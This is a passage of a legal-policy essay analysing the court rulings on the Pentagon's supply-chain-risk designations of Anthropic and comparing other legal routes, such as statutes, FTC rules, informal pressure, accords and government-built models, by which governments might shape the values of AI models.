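| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The defence authorization act for 2011 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
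| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | The D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review these actions |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

The formal designations were narrower than Hegseth's post. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a contractor under the § 3252 designation could still use Claude for other customers, and even as a licensed tool to write software for a military system. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported the boycott, though Hegseth never withdrew it.

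Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the president's directive, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces the decision. The judges thought the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company weighed less than the danger of a court managing the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war.

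### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on its First Amendment claim, which means that she considered the important facts undisputed and decided the claim without a trial. A company claiming retaliation in the Ninth Circuit must show that:

1. it did something the First Amendment protects;
2. the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing;
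3. the protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in that response.

The government then loses unless it proves that it would have done the same without any wish to retaliate, not just that it could have.

The government argued that the first element was missing because the parties were negotiating a contract, which involved "no speech or expressive conduct". Lin replied that contract talks can concern questions of great public importance, as the Supreme Court said in *Janus* (2018), a case about unions that bargain with the government over pay and benefits. She also cited *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), where the Court rejected a similar attempt to recast pressure on a speaker as regulation of business. Lin held that Anthropic engaged in protected speech when it told the department and the public where its limits were and why.

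The government didn't dispute the second element. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars, and trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

For the third, Lin relied on the timing and the officials' words. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". Michael's memo, the only analysis behind the designation, said Anthropic's risk level rose when it began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also thought announcing the penalties on social media, before anyone had issued the findings the statute requires, made little sense except as a way to make an example of the company.

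The government answered that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused the term without speaking publicly. Lin found that it hadn't proved this. The government's lawyers had told her that the real worry was that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model, whatever the contract allowed. She took this as a concession that accepting the term wouldn't have spared Anthropic the designation. That inference is doubtful, because on 24 February Hegseth had made acceptance the way to avoid the designation. Her better reason was that the department had worked under Anthropic's limits for two years, while giving it security clearances, and that no document mentioned a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public.

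Lin then explained that she hadn't used the more lenient *Pickering* balance because a permanent government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies go beyond the contractual power to cancel a contract or decline to award one. The government's lawyer had agreed at the hearing that *Pickering* doesn't cover actions beyond keeping or ending contracts. Lin added that making a public example of a supplier is meant to influence other companies, which is what a regulator does rather than a customer.

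She reached the same result under *Pickering*. Anthropic had spoken about the limits of government power over a new technology, not about a private grievance. She weighed that speech against the possibility that the company would poison a model, and found no evidence that it had tried or planned to. The government had originally feared that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but it dropped that concern after the company showed that it can't access a model after delivery.

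The officials' behaviour also suggested that they weren't very worried. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national defence three days before he called it a threat. Michael kept trying to sign a contract after labelling the company hostile. From April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that the company first deployed for cybersecurity. News reports said the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos.

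At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer wouldn't say no. That answer probably harmed the government more than any post, because *Umbehr* had settled thirty years earlier that it could not.

Lin also ruled that Hegseth had misapplied § 3252, which she read as covering hidden sabotage rather than an open argument about terms, and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. Her order restores Anthropic's right to compete for federal work, but she repeatedly wrote that the department could choose another supplier.

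### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under § 4713 and upheld it two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, used nearly the same elements as Lin: protected speech, a materially adverse action, and a causal link between them. He accepted the first two, writing in the passage that Reason reproduces that the First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion was plainly adverse.

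He found no link between them. In his view the department acted because the company had turned down a term that the department "deemed essential to national security". He concluded that the First Amendment didn't require the department to continue a relationship it considered dangerous.

Bot Mutiny reports that Katsas read "manipulate" in the statute as requiring no bad motive. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and on this reading that alone can count as manipulating a product so as to deny its function. He acknowledged the company's evidence that it can't access a model after delivery, but replied that the department would always need newer versions, which would carry whatever Anthropic had trained into them.

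The court also rejected the complaint about notice, with Katsas holding that any failure to give earlier notice had done no harm. The department had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, considered the company's response, and reaffirmed the designation on 3 June. The reaffirmation led Anthropic to file the second petition, which *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) describes.

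Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. Her dissent rests on the statute, which lists "manipulate" beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She therefore read "manipulate" to require deliberate subversion and deceit, which a supplier doesn't commit by openly enforcing its terms. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case wrongly states that she thought Anthropic fell within the definition of a supply chain risk. Because she would have struck down the exclusion on the statute alone, she didn't reach the First Amendment. The other two judges rejected the retaliation claim, so no judge on the panel wrote in its favour.

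### One timeline, two causes

Both judgments can stand because they rest on different statutes. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in § 3252, and he was reviewing a separate exclusion that Lin had no power to review. But the difference in wording doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about motive, since Hegseth signed both determinations on the same day for largely the same reasons.

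Each judge ruled out one possible cause of the department's action because it was not new. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the department had nevertheless given it a $200 million agreement in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. He concluded that the cause must have been Anthropic's final refusal, which was new. Lin pointed out that the usage limits were old too, and saw the change as Anthropic's decision to argue about them in public.

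The timing doesn't show which account is right, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the company's final refusal and its most prominent criticism of the department. The meeting two days earlier is better evidence for Katsas's account, because Hegseth threatened the designation and the wider ban then, and made both depend on whether Anthropic accepted the term. Lin's best answer is that newspapers had already been covering the dispute for weeks.

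Michael's memo partly supports each side. He wrote that the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and increased again when it sought what he called an approval role in operations. He apparently meant Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions to the two limits if the department telephoned. He mentioned the press and the question about the raid only after these points. Lin described the publicity as the principal reason, which overstates its place in the memo. But her test only requires speech to be a substantial factor, and Michael came close to admitting that it was when he listed Anthropic's public statements among his reasons for distrusting the company.

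Much therefore depends on which side has the burden of proof, because that side tends to lose when officials have mixed motives and the evidence is thin. Lin required the government to show that it would have acted the same way without the speech, while Katsas wrote that Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion.

The judges also interpreted the officials' language differently. Katsas called Hegseth's post "pungent" and thought such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging what the executive branch does. He read the post as a complaint about a contract, albeit an insulting one, since Hegseth had called Anthropic's conduct a "textbook case of how not to do business" with the Pentagon. Lin read the accusation that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the military as a complaint about public pressure. Katsas has the better reading of that phrase, because Trump's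 next words were about forcing the department to obey the company's terms of service. But a dispute over terms doesn't explain "Leftwing nut jobs", or Hegseth's promise of a "more patriotic service".

They also disagreed about Claude's refusals of requests from the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) in 2025. Lin treated them as a service problem. The agency was using the commercial model, Anthropic worked with it on a fix, and nobody at the CDC suspected malice. Katsas, in his opening summary, cited times when Claude's restrictions had kept it from doing what government users asked. He didn't name the CDC there, but its case fits. Both uses of the evidence are fair. The refusals are weak evidence of whether Anthropic would sabotage a customer, the question under § 3252. They do show that trained-in limits can obstruct a customer by accident, which is enough under Katsas's reading of § 4713.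 They also gave the department a reason for concern unrelated to speech.

The two courts also reviewed different actions, and this difference does the most to reconcile their results. Katsas asked why the Defense Department would stop using a product whose maker had refused its terms, and the refusal is a plausible answer. Lin had to explain broader actions. A disagreement about autonomous weapons was no reason for the government's personnel office to block Claude, and no reason to forbid a military supplier to use Claude in its private business. The further a penalty goes beyond the rejected contract, the less the rejection can explain it. On that basis, Lin was probably right about the president's directive and the boycott, but the exclusion from the department's own supply chain is a much closer question.

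### Reactions and appeals

Critics of the D.C. Circuit ruling have focused on the statute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary to interpret key parts of it, although Congress's own statements point to a different kind of threat. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the decision troubling because it widens what counts as a supply chain risk and creates uncertainty for contractors. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, had supported Anthropic in court.

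The most concrete of these criticisms is Henderson's warning that whichever developer replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Defense Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Katsas's reading does not limit this risk to disputes over weapons and surveillance. Every developer trains its model to refuse some requests, so under § 4713 a defence secretary could bring back much of the no-refusal condition that GSA deleted from its contract clause. The secretary would have to find that an exclusion was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough. But Katsas was deferential on the second finding as well, accepting that the department could make "a clean break" instead of examining each use of Claude separately.

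The ruling also has a reasonable defence. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, had backed the department in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will work. This justifies replacing the supplier, and possibly barring other contractors from building its model into military systems, but not the rest of what Trump and Hegseth ordered, which the D.C. Circuit wasn't reviewing.

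On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same panel or before all the court's active judges (en banc). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company says the majority gave the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, wrongly excused the lack of notice, and ignored the department's own statements about its motives. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that American companies could now face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

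Anthropic's due process argument may have the best chance. In August, in a case brought by the lidar maker Hesai, another panel of the same court held that the government must normally give a company notice and a chance to respond before labelling it a Chinese military company. Anthropic complains that it received less protection than "purported foreign terrorist organizations". Full courts often grant rehearing to settle conflicts between their own panels, so Anthropic could win a new hearing without the judges taking up the First Amendment.

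The court hadn't acted on the petition by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but they suggest that the panel's decision may not be final.

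In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April without asking for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Any appeal from the August judgment would also go to the Ninth Circuit, where the government's best precedent is *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026). In that case, the court let an executive order stand because it had a legitimate basis in national security and the hostile remarks appeared only in accompanying talking points. Lin distinguished the case on the ground that Trump and Hegseth expressed their hostility in the orders themselves.

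Lin's use of summary judgment is more vulnerable on appeal. Motive is usually a question for trial, and two appeals judges have now drawn the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. That makes it harder to argue that no reasonable person could side with the government, at least on the designation. The Ninth Circuit could accept her view of the law and still order a trial on why Hegseth acted.

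For now, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for the department. Civilian agencies can still buy Claude, for example through GSA's October agreement.

### Whether refusing a term is speech

Neither judge held that Anthropic's refusal to sign was itself an exercise of First Amendment rights. Lin protected what the company said about its limits, while Katsas treated the decision not to sign as a business matter.

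*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* supports Katsas on this point, because an unexplained refusal to sign a contract, like one to host military recruiters, doesn't show the reason for it. The company may object to the war, the price or the delivery date. Its explanation is protected speech, but an explanation doesn't turn every commercial decision into speech. If it did, any supplier could challenge the loss of a contract on First Amendment grounds by publicly explaining why it refused to sign.

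*O'Hare* limits that reasoning. The towing company in that case also lost its work for refusing a demand, and the city could have said that it was only enforcing its terms of business. The Supreme Court protected the refusal because the city had no right to demand political support. Under *AOSI*, likewise, an agency that blacklisted a health charity for declining to sign the pledge against prostitution couldn't have defended itself by saying that the dispute was mainly about a contract.

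Katsas's distinction between refusing a term and speaking holds only if the government may lawfully insist on the term. Neither court ruled on whether the term is constitutional. Anthropic claimed retaliation and did not argue that an any-lawful-use term compels speech. Lin expressly left undecided Anthropic's separate claim that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint.

That omission probably made little difference in this dispute, because a compelled speech claim against the contract term would have been weak. The omission would matter far more for a neutrality condition. Suppose an agency tells a developer to stop its commercial model from treating discrimination as the main cause of the gap in home ownership, and the developer refuses. If the agency then excludes the developer from all its purchases, the agency's lawyers will cite the D.C. Circuit and say that the company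 lost the work over a contract term. The developer will answer that the agency used this term to demand control over what the developer tells its private customers. A court would have to decide whether that demand was constitutional before it could treat the refusal as a mere failure to agree.

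## Other legal routes to setting the values of widely used models

A developer that can do without federal customers can refuse the government's purchasing terms. A government that wanted to set the values of widely used models might instead pass a law about their output, regulate them in the name of safety or consumer protection, privately pressure developers, negotiate voluntary commitments, or build its own model.

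### Orders about what a model may say

Suppose Congress required every chatbot to treat discrimination as a minor cause of the gap in home ownership. A developer couldn't avoid the law by turning down a contract, so the government couldn't use its best arguments, which all depend on its buying or funding something. If a court accepted that the developer or its users had First Amendment rights at stake, it would apply strict scrutiny or, on the reasoning of *303 Creative*, might not let the government justify the law at all.

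A law requiring even-handedness would probably fail too. *Moody* concerned a Texas law that barred large social media platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, and the majority said that a government may not "un-bias" private expression to suit itself. A general duty of accuracy has a similar problem. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about winning military medals, although nobody doubted that the claims were false. Many political answers aren't so clearly false, so an official enforcing a duty of accuracy would often be choosing between opinions.

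The government's best argument would be that a model's output is nobody's speech. Even if judges agreed, the government would still have to overcome listeners' rights, which are strongest against a law that removes an opinion from every product on the market.

### Safety and consumer protection rules

Legislators have much more freedom when their purpose is unrelated to opinion. A duty to protect model weights from theft barely affects speech. When a rule burdens expression only incidentally, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, the test from *O'Brien*, the draft-card case. A ban on giving out recipes for nerve agents is harder to classify, because officials have to read the output to enforce it. A court might apply strict scrutiny, but a carefully written ban should survive because the government's interest is compelling and the ban covers only a narrow category of material.

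The usual weakness of such laws is their breadth. The Minnesota law that xAI is challenging forbids companies to let users digitally undress people in images. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports that a company can face penalties of up to $500,000 even if it didn't know what a user was doing. xAI says its own policies already forbid such images. A company that can't guarantee perfect filtering might disable much lawful image editing, which gives xAI a reasonable argument even though almost everyone shares the law's aim. The Justice Department told the court that the law goes further than federal law, but took no position on whether to block it.

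Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. A judge could more easily justify an order addressing a proven danger to children than one that put outsiders in charge of all the company's future models.

Legislators can also require disclosure. A California law, A.B. 2013, makes developers publish information about their training data, and xAI challenged it as compelled speech. A federal judge found that the law was probably constitutional. In an excerpt on The Volokh Conspiracy, the judge treated the disclosures as commercial speech because they help customers compare models. xAI appealed, and the Knight Institute filed a brief in favour of transparency in the Ninth Circuit on 22 July (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Lawfare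 expects the result to depend on which level of scrutiny the appeals court chooses, and to affect other transparency laws.

Rules of this kind can make every popular model more cautious about weapons and more open about its origins, but they can't give it a political outlook. Supporters of the administration make nearly the same distinction. The America First Policy Institute wants federal law to distinguish child safety and transparency rules from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". The distinction is sound, but people disagree about what counts as "ideological", and Colorado's legislators would say they were protecting people from discrimination.

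### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

Colorado's law became the main target of Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, the same day Vought issued his neutrality memo. In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump objects that states increasingly make companies "embed ideological bias within models". His example is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he says "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

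Suppose a lending model predicts which applicants will default, and black applicants get lower scores on average because their incomes and credit histories differ. A developer that might be liable for the disparity has a reason to adjust the scores, and on Trump's theory the adjusted scores are less truthful. That complaint is fair if the developer has to replace its best forecast with a worse one. But sometimes a developer can choose between models that predict about equally well and produce different racial gaps, and it can then comply with the law without making its predictions less accurate.

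The idea that output is truthful until a state interferes is even harder to apply to a chatbot. *The Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, points out that a model is no use for most tasks after only its first stage of training. Developers have to choose which answers to reward before it becomes useful, so there is no useful unaltered version to go back to.

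Trump gave several agencies work to do:

- The attorney general had to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had to list burdensome state laws, including any that require models "to alter their truthful outputs" or that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment.
- Commerce also had to make states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, as far as the law allows.
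- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had to explain when federal law overrides state laws of this kind.

The order can't override a state law by itself. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) explains that the Justice Department still needs a federal statute or a constitutional provision to sue a state, and that courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own statute. The order has had more effect than the Brennan Center expected when it called it "little more than political theater". Within five months the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit, and within seven the FTC had published a proposal.

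### The suit against Colorado

xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* summarises its First Amendment claims: the law discriminates by content and viewpoint, and its disclosure duties compel speech. xAI said it would have to comply by "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model".

The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case later that month on a different ground, the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. It argued that the law makes companies prevent even unintentional disparities between races and sexes, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, the government claims that developers would have to discriminate by race and sex to comply.

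A company has argued in court that Colorado's law compels speech, but the federal government has not. The government may have avoided the argument for tactical reasons. If its lawyers told a judge that training a model is expression, developers challenging a neutrality condition would quote them. Relying on equal protection let the government attack Colorado's law without conceding that training is expression.

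The court hasn't ruled on either theory. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that when the court paused enforcement on 27 April, it told xAI to file a new motion or an amended complaint within 28 days of final state regulations or a replacement law. Colorado then replaced the law. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the new version drops many of the disputed provisions, which may leave the court with little or nothing to decide. Gibson's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) listed the case as ongoing on 1 June, with no decision on compelled speech.

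### The FTC's theory of deception

In July 2026 the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI companies that distort output for "undisclosed ideological objectives". According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies have told customers, "explicitly and implicitly", that their models aim to give users what they ask for, so a company that secretly trains its model towards some other goal deceives them. A state law that required the change is no defence. The FTC's example is a developer that slants factual answers to correct "historical injustices". Honest errors don't count as deception, and a company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

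Ordinary consumer law offers one route. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims, so the FTC could punish a developer that advertised an impartial model while secretly training it to favour one party. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, supports this use of the law because people who rely on a model for important decisions should know if it has been built to pursue other ends. However, he thinks other parts of the FTC's proposal depart from how it normally analyses deception.

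The word "implicitly" is the problem, because if selling a chatbot is itself a promise of objectivity, the FTC can judge any model's politics without finding a false advertisement. Public Knowledge and its co-authors compare this to the FTC telling a newspaper that readers expect the truth, so it must change its editing or print a permanent disclaimer, which no court would allow. The three groups go too far in arguing that even an impartially enforced neutrality standard discriminates by viewpoint, since it would treat both sides alike. But the standard would still depend on what a model says, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny anyway. The FTC should be able to win a case about a specific false claim, but not to enforce a general duty of ideological accuracy.

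### Regulating developers and buying from them

The federal government now objects when a state makes developers alter their models, but it requires its own suppliers to promise to alter theirs. It argues that Colorado regulated developers as a sovereign, while federal agencies act as customers. A developer that refuses an agency's terms loses a sale but doesn't break the law, as it would by defying Colorado.

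Trump drew that line in his December order. He told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws but not lawful state rules on "procurement and use of AI". Under such a law, Colorado could still insist on buying models tested for racial disparities, even if it couldn't require private lenders to test theirs. Critics including Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also accept the distinction, conceding that the neutrality order "may well be permissible" for the models the government buys.

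One objection is that the government hasn't acted only as a customer. The FTC's proposal applies much the same contrast between accuracy and ideology to products the government isn't buying, a year after Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate private models. The Department of Energy's contract clause could also go beyond a customer's role, and do what Trump accuses Colorado of doing by statute, if a developer could comply only by retraining the model it sells to everyone.

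The two positions also rest on different ideas of what an honest model is. In the dispute with Colorado, the administration treats changes made to satisfy a government as distortions of a truthful model. Under a neutrality condition, an agency may demand changes because the model as trained is slanted. Both can be right about particular models. The important question is then whether a change makes the answers better, and neither order gives a reliable way to tell.

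The distinction between the government as sovereign and as customer holds legally for a neutrality condition that governs only the agency's copy of a model. It doesn't help the FTC, which acts as a regulator. If an agency tried to control a developer's commercial model, the developer could fairly use the administration's complaints about Colorado against the administration itself.

### Informal pressure and *NRA v. Vullo*

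Officials who can't order a change may be able to frighten a company into making it. The leading case concerns Maria Vullo, then head of New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and banks. In 2017 the department began investigating insurance policies that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, endorsed for its members. Some of the policies unlawfully covered harm from deliberate crimes. After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, Vullo met executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market. According to the NRA, she told them she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

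That April, Vullo sent insurers and banks letters urging them to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. Lloyd's and two other companies later paid fines and agreed never to provide NRA-endorsed insurance programmes in New York, even lawful ones. The NRA sued Vullo, alleging that she had used her powers to punish its advocacy. An appeals court threw out the claim, reasoning that she had enforced the law and expressed her opinion.

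The Supreme Court unanimously revived the NRA's lawsuit in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not coerce private companies in order to suppress its speech. An official's conduct is coercive if a reasonable person would understand it, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's tone and regulatory power, whether the recipient felt threatened, and any mention of consequences. The NRA alleged that Vullo, who could directly penalise Lloyd's, had offered it leniency in exchange for cutting ties with the NRA. The insurers' real violations would not excuse such coercion.

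The Court ruled only on the NRA's allegations, and its decision in the NRA's favour didn't settle the case. In July 2025 the appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law hadn't been clear enough in 2018. An official who uses a new kind of pressure may therefore avoid paying damages, although a company can still ask a court to order the official to stop.

*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided less than a month after *Vullo*, shows how hard it is for anyone else to sue. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pushed platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19 and elections. Justice Barrett, writing for six justices, did not decide the First Amendment question. The plaintiffs had to show that a particular platform would probably restrict their posts in the near future because of a particular official. They couldn't, partly because the platforms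 had begun enforcing their own rules before much of the pressure started. Barrett also rejected their claim of a right to hear other people's posts as "startlingly broad", since it would let almost any user sue over anybody's censorship.

A chatbot's users would face the same obstacle. The developer has the best claim and usually the strongest motive to keep quiet.

Officials have already questioned companies about their chatbots' political answers. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots, asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, put Trump last. He suggested that the answers might violate the state's consumer protection law. Such a ranking is an opinion, and Bailey could investigate and sue, so his letters had two of the features that mattered in *Vullo*. In *Media Matters v. Paxton*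 (2025), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking a similar demand that the Texas attorney general had made of a media watchdog after it criticised the platform X. A company willing to fight such an inquiry would have a good chance of winning.

Grossi proposes making these cases easier to prove. If a company that depends on the government for a contract or licence can show suspicious timing or revealing public statements, the government would have to prove that it would have acted anyway. She would also require officials to have clear authority from Congress before using a discretionary power in a way that burdens speech. Courts already shift the burden of proof in some retaliation cases, as Judge Lin did for Anthropic. But Grossi's rule would help only companies willing to sue, and informal pressure works mainly on companies that are unwilling to.

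### Voluntary agreements and the White House accord

Negotiated commitments are harder to challenge because nobody orders the developer to do anything. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the companies (Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) agreed to four layers of oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards among the commitments.

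The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). At the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". But the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

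These commitments concern how companies check their models, not which opinions the models express, so they raise few free speech problems even if they become compulsory. They matter here for their method, and Tillipman describes how the same method could work with an executive order of June 2026. Under that order, developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before other trusted partners get them. Trump expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, but an agency can give a bidder credit for taking part and later make taking part a minimum requirement. Similarly, a federal security programme for cloud services began as budget office guidance, became a condition of sale in practice, and was then put into statute.

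The constitutional test depends on how the government obtains a company's promise. If the company is free to refuse, the government doesn't have to justify the promise. If officials obtain it by threatening the company because of its speech, *Vullo* applies. If they write it into contracts, the test is whether it controls speech outside the purchase, as in *AOSI*. Anthropic's exclusion makes it harder to know which has happened, because a developer that has watched a competitor lose all its federal business may sign without any official threatening it. A court would need evidence of a threat, and general caution among developers wouldn't be enough.

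Secrecy makes that evidence harder to find. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a watchdog group has sued for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for the most advanced models. If a future accord included promises about political balance, the public might learn who signed it but not how officials obtained the signatures.

### A model of the government's own

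A government that wants to spread its own values can build a model and say openly that this is its purpose. Public bodies can build models, as Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology did when they released an open model, Apertus, in September 2025. In the US, the Energy Department's Genesis Mission is meant to produce models for science. Their purpose isn't political, but they could show that the government has the capacity to build its own.

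If an agency wrote a model's values, put its own name on the model and took responsibility for its output, there would be a strong argument that the output was government speech. The model could then promote the administration's view of American history. The agency could also pay a developer to build the model, because a company that accepts the commission and leaves its own products unchanged gives up nothing outside the contract.

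Some limits would remain. The model couldn't promote a religion or treat users differently because of their race. Congress also regularly forbids agencies to spend money on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda", which federal auditors read as a ban on concealing that the government is the source of a message. And *Velazquez* would give people grounds to challenge a hidden instruction for the model to weaken any arguments against the government that it helps them write.

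The main obstacle is practical, because nobody has to use the government's model, and people who know that it argues for the administration may prefer a commercial one. This is the safest route legally because users can recognise the speaker and go elsewhere, but that may also make it the least effective.

### A government with the opposite aims

If a later administration replaced the Unbiased AI Principles with diversity principles, it might allow housing agencies to buy only models that treat systemic racism as a main cause of the racial gap in home ownership. Every argument that supports Trump's order as a purchasing rule would also support this one, and the same limit would apply. The rule could govern an agency's own copy of a model, but not the models developers sell to banks and students.

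The objections that Trump's critics now make would also apply to the new rule. It names a favoured opinion, so it looks like viewpoint discrimination when applied outside the government's own speech. To be consistent, conservatives who defended the 2025 order by arguing that a customer may choose its tools would have to accept the narrow version of the new rule. Consistency would also require progressives who called the 2025 order censorship to object to the broad version.

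Equal protection would place an extra limit on a diversity condition wherever the model helps decide what individuals receive. An agency may publish a poster showing people of every race, but it generally can't have a model raise or lower someone's score for housing aid because of race. After *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended race-conscious university admissions, a diversity goal would rarely justify such adjustments. The present neutrality condition avoids this problem because it doesn't ask for them.

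A rule requiring strict safety refusals would be easier to defend than either. An agency that buys only models that refuse to design pathogens is specifying what its tool does, and the rule doesn't depend on anyone's politics. The rule would discriminate by viewpoint if it also required models to refuse to write against vaccination but not in favour of it.

The precedents from the present disputes would also apply to the new government. A defence secretary who considered strict refusals essential to national security could rely on the D.C. Circuit's ruling to exclude a developer that wouldn't provide them. If the president then ordered every agency to drop that developer for complaining in the press, Judge Lin's ruling would protect it. Public Knowledge and its co-authors warn that an FTC with the power to punish ideological inaccuracy could use it against a model's answers on climate science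 or vaccine safety.

### The routes compared

| Route | Constitutional test | Example | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law requiring an opinion or political balance | Strict scrutiny, or an outright bar on compelled speech | The Texas social media law in *Moody* | Fails, unless courts decide that model output has little protection |
| Safety rule unrelated to viewpoint | Intermediate scrutiny; strict scrutiny if it singles out certain content | Minnesota's ban on digitally undressing people | Survives if narrow; vulnerable if broad |
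| Rule against deceiving customers | No protection for misleading commercial claims; strict scrutiny for a general duty of accuracy | The FTC's proposed statement | Valid against specific false claims; otherwise probably fails |
| Compulsory public disclosure | Lenient review for uncontroversial facts; stricter review for contested judgments | California's training-data law | Factual duties probably survive; the Ninth Circuit appeal may change the test |
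| Informal pressure | Whether a reasonable person would see a threat meant to punish or suppress speech | *NRA v. Vullo* | Unlawful if coercive, but users can rarely sue and developers may not want to |
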